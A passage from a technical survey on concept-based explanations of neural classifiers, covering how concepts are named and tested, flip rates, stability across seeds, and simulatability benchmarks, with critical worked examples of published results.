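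Their text and formula define "most" differently. The text uses the average over a label's sentences, while the formula uses the highest single value. If the sentences for "weak story" give a concept coefficients of 3, 0 and 0, and those for "flat characters" give 2, 2 and 1.5, the concept is named "weak story" under the formula and "flat characters" under the average. The average seems safer, since one odd sentence can't determine the name. Both rules give every concept a label, even if nothing on the list fits, so it makes sense to leave a concept unnamed when its coefficient is below a set minimum. In Poché and colleagues' tests with simulated readers, o1CA was less helpful than plain word lists.

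The more common approach is to show a language model the texts and ask it for a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method for sparse autoencoders, which is to give the model some texts with a high coefficient and some with a low one and ask what the high-coefficient texts have in common. This requires at least one language model call per concept, which is manageable for 20 concepts but a lot for thousands.

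The labels can be very specific. Peng and colleagues list "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" for a unit trained on Congressional speeches, and "a person named Katie or Kathryn" for another. But the labels fit less closely than their wording suggests. One headline that activates the unit labeled "protests or actions of dissent" is "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", which may have nothing to do with a protest.

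The label depends heavily on the choice of examples. By default, Interpreto gives the language model the 30 tokens with the highest coefficients and no surrounding words. That can work for a concept like "dental", but it would hide the difference between "funny" and "not funny". The user can add context or draw examples from the whole range of coefficients. Interpreto implements only the labelling step of a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, so users have to test the labels themselves.

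Image researchers have the same problem. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) call the automatic naming of visual concepts "unprincipled". They argue that the usual checks, looking at examples or using an image-text model to measure how similar the description is to the picture, don't show whether the description is faithful to the concept.

### Starting from the names

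The method by Akash and colleagues for image networks, language-anchored decomposition, reverses the order and starts from the names. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 short descriptions for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for "cat". Filters remove the class name, generic words and near-duplicates.
2. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, rates every description at every position in the training images. A small red circle drawn on the image marks the position.
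3. The ratings form a matrix S with one row per position and one column per description. The method keeps S fixed and learns only the directions W, by minimising ½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖² with W ≥ 0.
4. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares, without CLIP.

Step 3 is an easier problem than ordinary NMF, which learns both matrices. Fitting one class took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE. Preparation takes most of the time, about 15 seconds for the descriptions and 6 for the CLIP ratings, but both can be stored and reused.

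To test whether the names contribute to the result or only label it, Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed ratings with learned coefficients, which turns the method back into NMF. On 500 ImageNet classes, predictions from the rebuilt activations still always matched the original predictions. The insertion score fell slightly, from 0.973 to 0.942, but the score for deleting the top concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions that the classifier uses.

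This result doesn't show that the names are correct. If someone swapped "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the fit, the explanations would change but all three scores would stay the same. A high deletion score also doesn't require names, since CRAFT reached 0.808 and FACE 0.939 on the same classes without using any language. A better control would keep the coefficients fixed but take them from descriptions of an unrelated class. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the benefit would come from fixing the coefficients, not from what the words mean.

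The method also can't find a concept that nobody listed. Worse, it can file such a concept under another name. Suppose the network responds to a watermark with direction d, and that the watermark tends to appear wherever CLIP gives "pointy ears" a high rating, so that its coefficients are c·s_1, where s_1 is the column of ratings for "pointy ears". Then

s_1 w_1ᵀ + (c·s_1) dᵀ = s_1 (w_1 + c·d)ᵀ

The fit is perfect, but the watermark's influence now counts as "pointy ears". Removing that concept would damage the prediction, so a deletion test would not reveal the mistake. Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's higher deletion score to its freedom to use unnamed directions, which could include one for a watermark.

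Peng and colleagues make a more general distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. For known concepts, simpler tools often do better. They cite a comparison on 113 detection tasks in which classifiers trained on the units of a sparse autoencoder did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. But an auditor who works only from a list of known concepts can't discover new ones, so it is worth also running an unguided decomposition and looking for concepts that aren't on the list.

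A plausible concept name can mislead a doctor who sees only the name and not where the concept appears in the image. In Akash and colleagues' tests, the deletion score was 0.954 on photographs of the retina but only 0.418 on photographs of skin lesions. Concepts such as "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" were mostly located on the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin rather than on the pigment inside, which matters most to a dermatologist.

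The method does not require images. For film reviews, a language model could rate every sentence for concepts such as "tired jokes" and "weak story", and the ratings could serve as the fixed coefficients, though Akash and colleagues did not try this.

### How a name goes wrong

People disagree about what to name a concept, and Jourdan and colleagues concede that this applies to the names they chose. They suggest finding a common theme with a topic model, which groups words that occur together. That would make the naming more repeatable, but a topic model can return the same wrong theme every time. Having two people name each concept independently takes little effort and shows which concepts are ambiguous.

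Top examples are also unrepresentative. In a collection of 5,000 sentences, COCKATIEL counts a concept as present in 500, so the top ten are only 2% of them. Those ten might all call a film the worst ever made, while the other 490 contain any kind of superlative, including "the best popcorn in town". Reading a few sentences from the middle of the range and a few from just below the threshold would reveal this broader pattern.

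A mixed concept is harder to notice because people are good at finding a phrase that covers everything. The mixtures in the NMF example would probably be named "bad writing", and each top excerpt would seem to confirm that name. Sorting the top excerpts into groups before naming anything can help reveal a mixture. If half are about jokes and half about plot, it's better to write down both than to look for a word that covers them. Some concepts, such as number 13 in the table of word lists, should stay unnamed. Listing it as "concept 13, meaning unclear" is less satisfying but more honest than calling it "academic vocabulary".

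### Testing a name

A good name for a concept should let someone predict the concept's coefficient on texts that weren't used to choose the name. Peng and colleagues describe a way to automate this test. A language model marks the texts that contain the named idea, and the researcher measures how well its marks agree with the true coefficients.

Suppose the concept is present in 40 of 200 new sentences. An annotator who sees only the name "tired jokes" marks 50 sentences, and 30 of them contain the concept. About 10 would by chance, so the name is informative. The annotator found 75% of the sentences that contain the concept, but 40% of the marked sentences lack it, which suggests the name is too broad. "Jokes the reviewer has heard before" might be more accurate. If the annotator had marked only 15 sentences and all of them had contained the concept, the name would be too narrow.

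The test sentences determine how demanding the test is. If the sentences without the concept all come from positive reviews, the name "complaint" will score as well as "tired jokes", so the test should also include complaints about other things and praise for jokes. Repeating the test with a vaguer name shows whether the specific one adds anything. If a language model marks the sentences, it should preferably not be the model that proposed the name, because it could make the same mistake in both steps. A person should also check a sample of the marks.

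Agreement on existing texts can still come from something that often appears alongside the named idea. Editing the texts tests this more directly. For concept 14, one could take a set of dentists' biographies and change only the Indian names and places, replacing "Patel" with "Miller" and "Delhi" with "Denver". If the coefficient drops sharply, the concept responds to Indian names and places. If it hardly changes, the concept was misnamed. Adding the Indian names to photographers' biographies would show whether they can raise the coefficient without any mention of dentistry.

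## Testing whether the model uses the concepts

A concept can have a fitting name and still not affect any of the classifier's predictions. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activation, run the classification head on the result, and compare the new predictions with the original ones. They can replace the whole activation with its reconstruction, remove concepts in order of importance, or remove just one. They also repeat the discovery with a new random seed or different texts, because a concept that appears in only one run may be due to chance.

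### Recovery accuracy

Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the head predicts the same class from the rebuilt activation as from the original. If 30 of 1,000 reviews change class, recovery accuracy is 97%. The comparison uses the classifier's own predictions, so the concepts must also reproduce its mistakes.

A low value shows that the concepts miss something the head needs, but a high value is much less informative. If a classifier labels 70% of tweets inoffensive, a method that reconstructs the same inoffensive activation for every tweet reaches 70%, and a single concept that restates the label reaches 100%. The predicted class can also stay the same while its probability changes, so it is worth comparing both. Bhusal and colleagues found that, for pictures of English springers, a breed of dog, reconstructions from CRAFT and ICE kept the correct label but gave considerably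 different class probabilities.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object, more basically, that a classifier doesn't compute its predictions from post-hoc concepts, so researchers can only approximate how important those concepts are. Their image classifier has a sparse autoencoder inside it, and each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. But it is a new classifier, so it can't explain an existing one. The objection is also weaker for a classifier with a linear head, where the concepts' contributions add up to the class score except for an unexplained remainder.

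### Deletion and insertion curves

To produce a deletion curve, researchers set the concepts' coefficients to zero one by one, starting with the most important concept, and record the class score after each step. An insertion curve starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. Researchers summarise each curve by an area, but not always the same one. For deletion, Fel and colleagues use the area under the curve, so lower values are better, while Bhusal and colleagues use the area above it, so higher values are better.

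Take the film review with one unit each of "tired jokes" and "weak story". Its score for "negative" is 1.5, to which the jokes contribute 2.5 and the story 1.0:

| Order of removal | Start | After one removal | After both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, then story | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Story, then jokes | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

A random order picks each row half the time, so its average is −0.25.

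Jourdan and colleagues ran both tests on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews, using 10 sets of 10,000 reviews each. They removed or added COCKATIEL's concepts in order of their Sobol indices, in random order, and in reversed Sobol order. In both tests the Sobol order did better than the random order and much better than the reversed one. They conclude that the explanations are faithful to the model.

This is weak evidence, because a random order is easy to beat. Suppose three concepts contribute 1.5 each and 17 others contribute 0.4 each. A ranking that puts one of the three large concepts first and shuffles the other 19 would also beat a random order on average. Repeating the test on ten sets of reviews makes the result more precise but doesn't strengthen the baseline. The sets also aren't independent, since IMDB has only 50,000 reviews and ten sets of 10,000 must overlap.

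Comparing a ranking with its reverse adds nothing to the comparison with a random order when the head is linear, as it is in COCKATIEL, and the curve records the class score. Reversing the order of removal reverses the sequence of drops, so the averages for the two orders are always equally far from the random average, on opposite sides. In the table, −0.5 and 0.0 are each 0.25 away from −0.25. Any ranking that beats a random order therefore beats its own reverse by twice as much.

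Two other baselines would be more informative. One ranks the concepts by the size of their coefficients, which ignores the head, so the Sobol order should clearly beat it. The other ranks them by their contributions, which is optimal for a linear head, so comparing it with the Sobol order would show how far the Sobol order is from optimal.

Even a perfect ranking is weak evidence for the concepts, because all the orders use the same list. Twenty random directions ranked by importance would also beat the same directions in random order. Testing the concepts themselves requires comparing different decompositions, as Bhusal and colleagues did for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. Their deletion score was 0.89 for FACE, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.06 over five runs. FACE has an advantage here because its training objective already includes the head's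 predictions.

### Flip rate

The flip rate of a concept is the share of texts for which removing that concept alone changes the predicted class. Le Bail and colleagues compare the prediction after removal with the prediction from the full reconstruction, not the one from the original activation, so a flip occasionally restores a prediction that the reconstruction had changed.

The flip rate misses effects that are too small to change the predicted class. Suppose a review with two units of "tired jokes" and one of "weak story" scores 4.0. Removing "tired jokes" lowers the score by 5.0 and flips the prediction. Removing "weak story" only lowers the score to 3.0, so the prediction stays the same even though the concept contributed to it. Flip rates are therefore low for confident classifiers, and the change in class probabilities is a useful second measure.

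Flip rates can also be low because several concepts carry the same information. In one experiment with Pythia-1B on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues grouped the concepts by the class they were most active in and removed growing shares of each group. At first, removing the plain sparse autoencoder's concepts reduced accuracy less than removing those of the other methods. Once a whole group was gone, accuracy fell about as much as it did with ClassifSAE. The plain autoencoder's concepts did matter, but while some of them remained, they could still supply the same information as those removed. If a flip rate looks surprisingly low, it helps to remove similar concepts together.

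The result also depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose a concept is active in 100 of 10,000 texts, and removing it flips the classifier's prediction for 60 of them. Its conditional flip rate, over only the texts where it is active, is 60%. Its global flip rate, over all the texts, is 0.6%. The conditional rate is useful to someone whose text contains the concept, while the global rate shows how much the concept matters to the classifier overall. A conditional rate should be reported with the number of texts it covers, since a concept active in only one text scores 100% if removing it flips that prediction.

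### Activations that no text produces

All these tests run the head on activations that may be unlike any it received during training, which matters most when the head is non-linear. If one concept represents the average activation and is strong in every review, removing it leaves a vector that no review could produce. Decoder models also rescale the final vector before scoring the next token, so removing a large concept magnifies whatever remains.

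The probe test by Garg and colleagues provides a likely example. Removing a concept from RoBERTa's vectors reversed most of the probe's predictions, and the probe had only ever seen unmodified vectors. As controls, they also removed two other kinds of direction. On film reviews, the accuracies were:

| Direction removed | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 82% |
| Random direction | 82% | 82% |
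| Another concept that is active elsewhere in the data | 62% | 78% |
| Concept of the most influential token | 6% | 53% |

A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the network uses, so removing it should have little effect. Removing another concept is a harder comparison, and for RoBERTa it causes a loss of 26 points. So some of the damage comes from removing any learned direction. The chosen concept did more damage than the other concepts in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. However, Garg and colleagues preferred control concepts far from the chosen one, which makes this test easier to pass.

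Fel and colleagues measured how unusual reconstructed activations are by calculating how far they lie from the nearest original ones. For the image network ResNet50, the score was 0.36 with PCA and 0.29 with K-means and NMF. One can apply the same calculation to activations after removing a concept. Another check is to replace the concept's coefficient with its average, or with its value in a different text, instead of zero. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the unusual activation and not from the loss of the concept.

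### Five methods on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with HI-Concept, ConceptSHAP, ICA and a plain sparse autoencoder. They used seven language models and four datasets: AG News, IMDB, tweets labelled as offensive or not, and tweets labelled by sentiment. They took 20 concepts from each method. Five of the models were fine-tuned classifiers. The two largest, Mistral and Llama, kept their original weights and received a learned prompt for each task.

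All the methods had similar recovery accuracy on BERT. Averaged over the four datasets, it ranged from 96.5% for ConceptSHAP to 99.5% for ICA. The range was wider on Llama, from 88.9% for the plain autoencoder to 98.3% for HI-Concept.

The flip rates differed far more. These are conditional rates in percent, averaged over concepts and datasets:

| Model | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE | ConceptSHAP | ICA | Plain SAE |
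|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.7 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.8 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-J | 26.2 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.4 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama-8B | 7.3 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 16.0 |

ICA has nearly perfect recovery and low flip rates, probably because its concepts are active in every text and each contributes only a little to the decision.

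Le Bail and colleagues also wanted to know whether the texts that activate a concept have something in common. Their measure, ConceptSim, works as follows:

1. Split a concept's coefficients into a high and a low group, choosing the boundary that makes each group as uniform as possible. The texts in the high group count as active.
2. Turn each active text into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
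3. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of active texts.
4. Average over the concepts, weighting each by its number of pairs.

To compare datasets, they subtract the average similarity of all pairs of texts in the dataset and divide by the standard deviation:

| Model | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE | ConceptSHAP | ICA | Plain SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
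| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Llama-8B | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

ClassifSAE scores 0.45 on BERT, meaning two texts that share a concept are 0.45 standard deviations more alike than two random texts. This difference is modest, though it is the best result for BERT.

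ConceptSim can score concepts misleadingly because its sentence encoder responds strongly to topic. Complaints about weak stories in a western and a romantic comedy may look dissimilar, while a concept that meant only "western" would score well. Weighting by pairs also gives common concepts most of the influence, since a concept active in 1,000 texts has about a hundred times as many pairs as one active in 100.

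In AG News, a high score may also only reflect that the texts share a class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had a similar problem with images, where concepts found within one class look consistent because all their pictures show the same kind of object. They therefore subtract the score of a random concept when they compute consistency. For text, one could subtract the similarity between texts chosen at random within the same class.

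### Influence against coherence

HI-Concept has the highest flip rate on six of the seven models, but its ConceptSim is below ConceptSHAP's on all of them. ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim on six models and usually the second-highest flip rate. Le Bail and colleagues see a trade-off between influence and coherence that no current method fully resolves.

The training objectives explain much of this. HI-Concept's causal loss is close to the flip rate, and ClassifSAE's activation limit favours small groups of similar texts, so each does well on the test closest to its own objective. ConceptSHAP is an exception, since it optimises completeness but has the lowest recovery accuracy on BERT. Tuning may be part of the reason. Le Bail and colleagues started ConceptSHAP with a strict threshold for active concepts and relaxed it only if recovery was below 80%, their minimum for all methods.

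The two largest models don't fit the general pattern. On Mistral, the plain autoencoder has a slightly higher flip rate than ClassifSAE. On Llama, its flip rate is more than twice that of HI-Concept. Le Bail and colleagues chose the autoencoder's 20 concepts with a classifier trained on its units, but the autoencoder's own training didn't reward influence on the model's predictions.

Averaging over datasets also hides large differences. On BERT, HI-Concept's flip rate was 53.0% for AG News, 38.5% for IMDB and 25.4% for tweet sentiment, but only 1.7% for offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reached 10.3%. ClassifSAE's ConceptSim is not always the highest, although Le Bail and colleagues write that it is consistently higher than that of the other methods. For BERT on IMDB, it scored 0.3045 before standardisation, below the plain autoencoder's 0.3096.

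The ranking also depends on the use of conditional rates, which Le Bail and colleagues chose so as not to penalise concepts that are active in few texts. The global rates can be estimated roughly by multiplying each rate on BERT by the share of texts in which the method's concepts are active. This gives about 11% for HI-Concept, 2.5% for ICA, 2% for ConceptSHAP, 0.9% for ClassifSAE and 0.3% for the plain autoencoder. ClassifSAE drops from second place to fourth because of its design, since a concept that is active in a tenth of the texts can flip at most a tenth of them.

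ClassifSAE's narrow, coherent concepts are probably more useful for explaining single texts than this estimate suggests. HI-Concept looks better for finding directions that control the output, provided a check shows that its effects don't come from unrealistic activations. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not be real.

### Do the same concepts come back?

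A stability test repeats the discovery several times and compares the concepts from each pair of runs. Concepts have no fixed order, so the test first matches them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count an autoencoder unit as shared if its similarity to its partner is at least 0.7. Each unit has one vector for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it, and both must match.

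That threshold is too lenient for NMF. Suppose one run finds "tired jokes" (2, 0, 1) and "weak story" (0, 1, 1), and another finds the mixtures (4, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2). The best matching pairs "tired jokes" with the first mixture at a similarity of 0.96 and "weak story" with the second at 0.71. Both concepts count as shared, although neither mixture separates the two complaints. Vectors without negative entries can never point in opposite directions, so their similarities tend to be high. Comparing the two runs' coefficients on the same texts helps reveal such false matches. In a review with two units of "tired jokes" and one of "weak story", "weak story" has a coefficient of one in the first run, but its match in the second run has a coefficient of zero.

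Repeating the method with a new seed (for NMF, new random starting values) shows whether it chooses arbitrarily between equally good decompositions. Repeating it on a different subset of texts shows whether a concept depends on a few examples. Repeating it after fine-tuning the classifier again shows whether a concept is specific to this classifier or would appear in any classifier trained for the task.

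The main evidence on seeds comes from generative language models. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Each had about 32,000 units, of which only 42% were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in each appeared in none of the others.

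Larger autoencoders overlapped less between runs, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients were more stable than the popular TopK kind. Units that appeared in only one run could still have good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly accurately where it was active. So a convincing description is not evidence that another run would find the same concept.

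Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what the unstable units have in common. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each unit reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable units, even when four times as many unstable units were removed.

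The unstable units also covered roughly the same region of activation space in different runs, so they weren't random noise. That region has fewer dimensions than the one covered by the stable units. The autoencoders seem to divide it differently from run to run, much as different NMF solutions can divide the same activations differently. It may therefore be safer to interpret or remove such units as a group.

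Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a remedy. They pooled the units from several autoencoders, dropped near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from the units that reappeared most often. After brief training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But training also made some of its units less reproducible again, so accurate rebuilding and reproducibility may be somewhat in tension. Other remedies they cite include tying each direction to examples from the data, combining several autoencoders, and ordering the units so that the first few have to rebuild as much of the activation as possible.

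### What carries over to classifiers

None of these autoencoder experiments used the last layer of a text classifier, where results could be better or worse. ClassifSAE on BERT has about 1,500 units, far fewer than the autoencoders above, and smaller autoencoders tend to be more stable. But it is a TopK autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in the last layer than in the middle ones. It also has far less training data. On AG News it trains on each of the 120,000 texts about 80 times, while the autoencoders for Pythia-160M trained on 8 billion tokens.

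The closest evidence for text classifiers comes from layer 8 of the fine-tuned RoBERTa that Garg and colleagues studied. They trained a sparse autoencoder with three seeds and removed its ten most active directions from each review. The probe's accuracy then averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between seeds, compared with 0.1 points for their own method, CLVQ-VAE. They did not match the concepts across seeds, but such a large spread means a single run could give a very misleading estimate of the directions' influence.

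The best evidence on the last layer itself comes from image networks, where Fel and colleagues found that NMF's directions were much more stable than PCA's across subsets of the data. They didn't vary the seed, so anyone who explains a text classifier should measure stability directly. Five runs of ClassifSAE on BERT take about 15 minutes.

### Controls with random networks

A random-network control applies the whole method to a model with the same architecture but untrained weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions. This result also comes from language models rather than classifiers, but the likely reason applies to both. Even an untrained transformer gives each word its own vector, so texts that share words tend to get similar activations. A concept made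 up of "dentist", "dental" and "teeth" may therefore reflect the texts more than what the classifier has learned.

For a fine-tuned classifier, the pretrained model is a useful second control. Concepts that appear only after fine-tuning are good candidates for what the classifier learned from its task, though concepts that were already present may also matter because the new head can use them. Both controls can be used to judge names and ConceptSim, but they are less useful for flip rates, since a head with random weights can also respond strongly to a direction.

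### A minimum set of checks

The following checks are feasible for a last-layer classifier with about 20 concepts. The first four should use texts that were not used to find the concepts.

| Check | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Recovery accuracy, compared with always predicting the most common class | The concepts miss information that the head needs. More concepts or a guided method may help. |
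| Deletion curve, compared with a ranking by coefficient size and with an equal number of random directions | If the ranking by size does as well, the importance scores add little. If the random directions do as well, the concepts are no better than arbitrary ones. |
| Flip rate and change in probability for each concept, over active texts and over all texts | Low values on both suggest that the head ignores the concept or that another concept duplicates it. A high value only on active texts suggests a rare but decisive concept. |
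| The same removal, with the average coefficient instead of zero | If the effect disappears, it probably came from an unrealistic activation. |
| Five runs with new seeds and five with different subsets of the texts | A concept that changes with the seed is one of several possible ways to divide the activations. One that changes with the texts depends on too few examples. |
| The whole method on a network with random weights | If the concepts look equally coherent and have equally convincing names, these qualities are no evidence of what the classifier learned. |

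## Testing whether the explanation helps its reader

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without helping the person who reads it. Researchers test whether it helps by checking whether its concepts match ideas people already use (human alignment), or whether someone who has studied it can predict the classifier's outputs (simulatability). An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a beer classifier may represent "colour and foam" cleanly without using it, so knowing about this concept won't help anyone predict the ratings. The classifier may also rely on the length of a review, which matches no aspect of beer but would make the ratings easy to predict.

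### The beer-review test

Jourdan and colleagues tested alignment on the 994 annotated beer reviews by measuring how well COCKATIEL's best-matching concept located the passages about each of four aspects, such as taste. RoBERTa had learned only from the overall ratings.

They compared the results with classifiers that explain themselves by selecting excerpts. The strongest was ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, also trained on the overall rating alone. ConRAT picks one excerpt of fixed length for each concept and predicts the rating from these excerpts. The averages over the four aspects are:

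| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL, 20 concepts | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT, 20-word excerpts | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| COCKATIEL, 10 concepts | 39.5 | 58.4 | 45.5 |
| ConRAT, 10-word excerpts | 38.2 | 17.6 | 23.8 |

Jourdan and colleagues write that COCKATIEL outperforms the other methods on precision, recall and F1. This holds for average recall and F1, but with 20 concepts its average precision is lower than ConRAT's. The gap is large on taste, where COCKATIEL scores 36.1 and ConRAT 56.5. Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), repeats the figures and the claim.

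A bigger problem with the comparison is that the published table pairs the methods under l = 20 and l = 10, as if l were the same setting for both. It is the number of concepts for COCKATIEL but the number of words in each excerpt for ConRAT. ConRAT used ten concepts in both cases, and Antognini and Faltings kept the five that overlapped least.

ConRAT's score depends strongly on excerpt length. Averaged over all five annotated aspects, including the reviewer's overall impression, its F1 was 44.9 with 20 words and 28.0 with ten. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) adds an F1 of 17.5 for five words. Short excerpts can't cover long passages. With ten-word excerpts, 45.3% of the words ConRAT chose for taste were correct, and those correct words covered 13.1% of the annotated text on taste. The taste passages must therefore average about 35 words per review.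 A perfect ten-word excerpt would cover 29% of them and reach an F1 of about 45, below the 50.9 that COCKATIEL scored with ten concepts.

The 22-point gap at l = 10 therefore comes mostly from excerpt length. Comparing both COCKATIEL results with ConRAT's 40.9 is fairer and leaves COCKATIEL about 5 or 6 points ahead.

Even this lead is partly due to how the test was set up. Jourdan and colleagues used the annotations to pick the best of 20 concepts for each aspect, while Antognini and Faltings matched five concepts to five aspects by hand. Choosing the concepts on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage. COCKATIEL also works with whole sentences here, as the annotators did, which helps its recall. The comparison also omits the fifth aspect, the overall impression, on which ConRAT did best (60.7 with 20 words).

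COCKATIEL's concepts do locate the aspects better than chance. By the same calculation, palate takes up about 16 of the 184 words in an average review. Marking every word as "palate" would therefore give an F1 of about 16, while COCKATIEL's palate concept, its weakest, scored 32.4. But this doesn't show that the match has anything to do with rating beers, because a pretrained RoBERTa that was never trained on ratings might separate foam from flavour just as well.

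Jourdan and colleagues also point out that the test does not account for how much each concept matters to the prediction. It measures whether COCKATIEL can find understandable concepts. They left simulatability for later work.

Antognini and Faltings showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a single excerpt, without the rest of the review, and asked them to guess which of the five aspects it described and whether the opinion was positive. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. ConRAT's excerpts gave the highest success rate of the five methods. The workers could tell what the excerpts were about, but Antognini and Faltings didn't ask them to predict ConRAT's ratings of new beers.

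### How ConSim measures simulatability

ConSim, the framework by Poché and colleagues, tests whether concepts help a reader predict a classifier. A language model takes the reader's place, because testing this many methods on people would be too expensive. One test works as follows:

1. Choose 40 texts that cover the classes evenly. The classifier must have got 20 right and 20 wrong. Divide them at random into 20 for learning and 20 for evaluation.
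2. In the initial phase, describe the task to the simulated reader. Some prompts add a global explanation, which lists the words that describe each concept and marks how strongly it counts for or against each class.
3. In the learning phase, show the 20 learning texts with the classifier's predictions. Some prompts add a local explanation, which lists the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
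4. In the evaluation phase, show the other 20 texts without predictions or explanations and ask what the classifier would predict. An explanation at this point could give the answer away.
5. The score is the share of the classifier's predictions that the reader guesses correctly.

Including so many of the classifier's mistakes is important because a reader who ignored the classifier and gave the correct label every time would score only about 50%. To do better, the reader has to predict some of the mistakes.

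Poché and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Global explanation | Examples with predictions | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | no | no |
| Task and concepts | yes | no | no |
| Examples only | no | yes | no |
| Examples and concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Everything | yes | yes | yes |

They also ran each prompt with the class names hidden, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". A language model can recognise a surgeon's biography without help, so hiding the name was meant to make it rely on the explanation.

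The main simulated reader was GPT-4o-mini. The experiment covered 24,560 settings (23,360 in an appendix), combining four datasets and five classifiers with various samples, decompositions, ways of describing concepts and prompts. Model use cost about $7 in total.

### Ranking methods by pairwise wins

A score of 60% means something different with two classes than with ten, so Poché and colleagues compared methods only within the same setting. They combined the results with Copeland's method, a voting rule that treats each setting as a ballot. In each setting, a method earns 2 points for a win against another method, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It beats the other method overall if it earns at least half of the available points, and methods are ranked by how many others they beat.

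This rule ignores the size of each win. Suppose NMF beats ICA by 5 percentage points in six settings and loses by 20 points in four. NMF ranks higher, although ICA's average score is 5 points better. A small win can also be due to chance, because one different guess among 20 texts changes a score by 5 points. Poché and colleagues therefore also tested whether the average differences were statistically significant, and most were.

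These are the ranks with GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is best and a plus sign marks a classifier fine-tuned with an added ReLU:

| Classifier | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw dimensions | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT+ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5+ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
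| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

NMF came first overall, but it ran only on the two classifiers with non-negative activations. Sparse autoencoders and ICA tied for second. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. How much an explanation helped also varied between datasets. On IMDB film reviews, giving no explanation ranked second, behind NMF.

Poché and colleagues tried from 3 to 500 concepts and used separate texts to choose the best number for each method and dataset, rather than fixing it at 10 or 20. The chosen number was often very high. The reader still saw a short list, because the prompt left out every concept with less than 5% of the total importance for all classes. NMF's first place is therefore not direct evidence for a decomposition into 20 concepts.

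Lists of each concept's most activating words (CMAW) ranked above concept labels written by OpenAI's o1 model (o1CA), both overall and on all four datasets. The o1 labels did better only for the T5 classifier. On IMDB, they ranked below giving no explanation.

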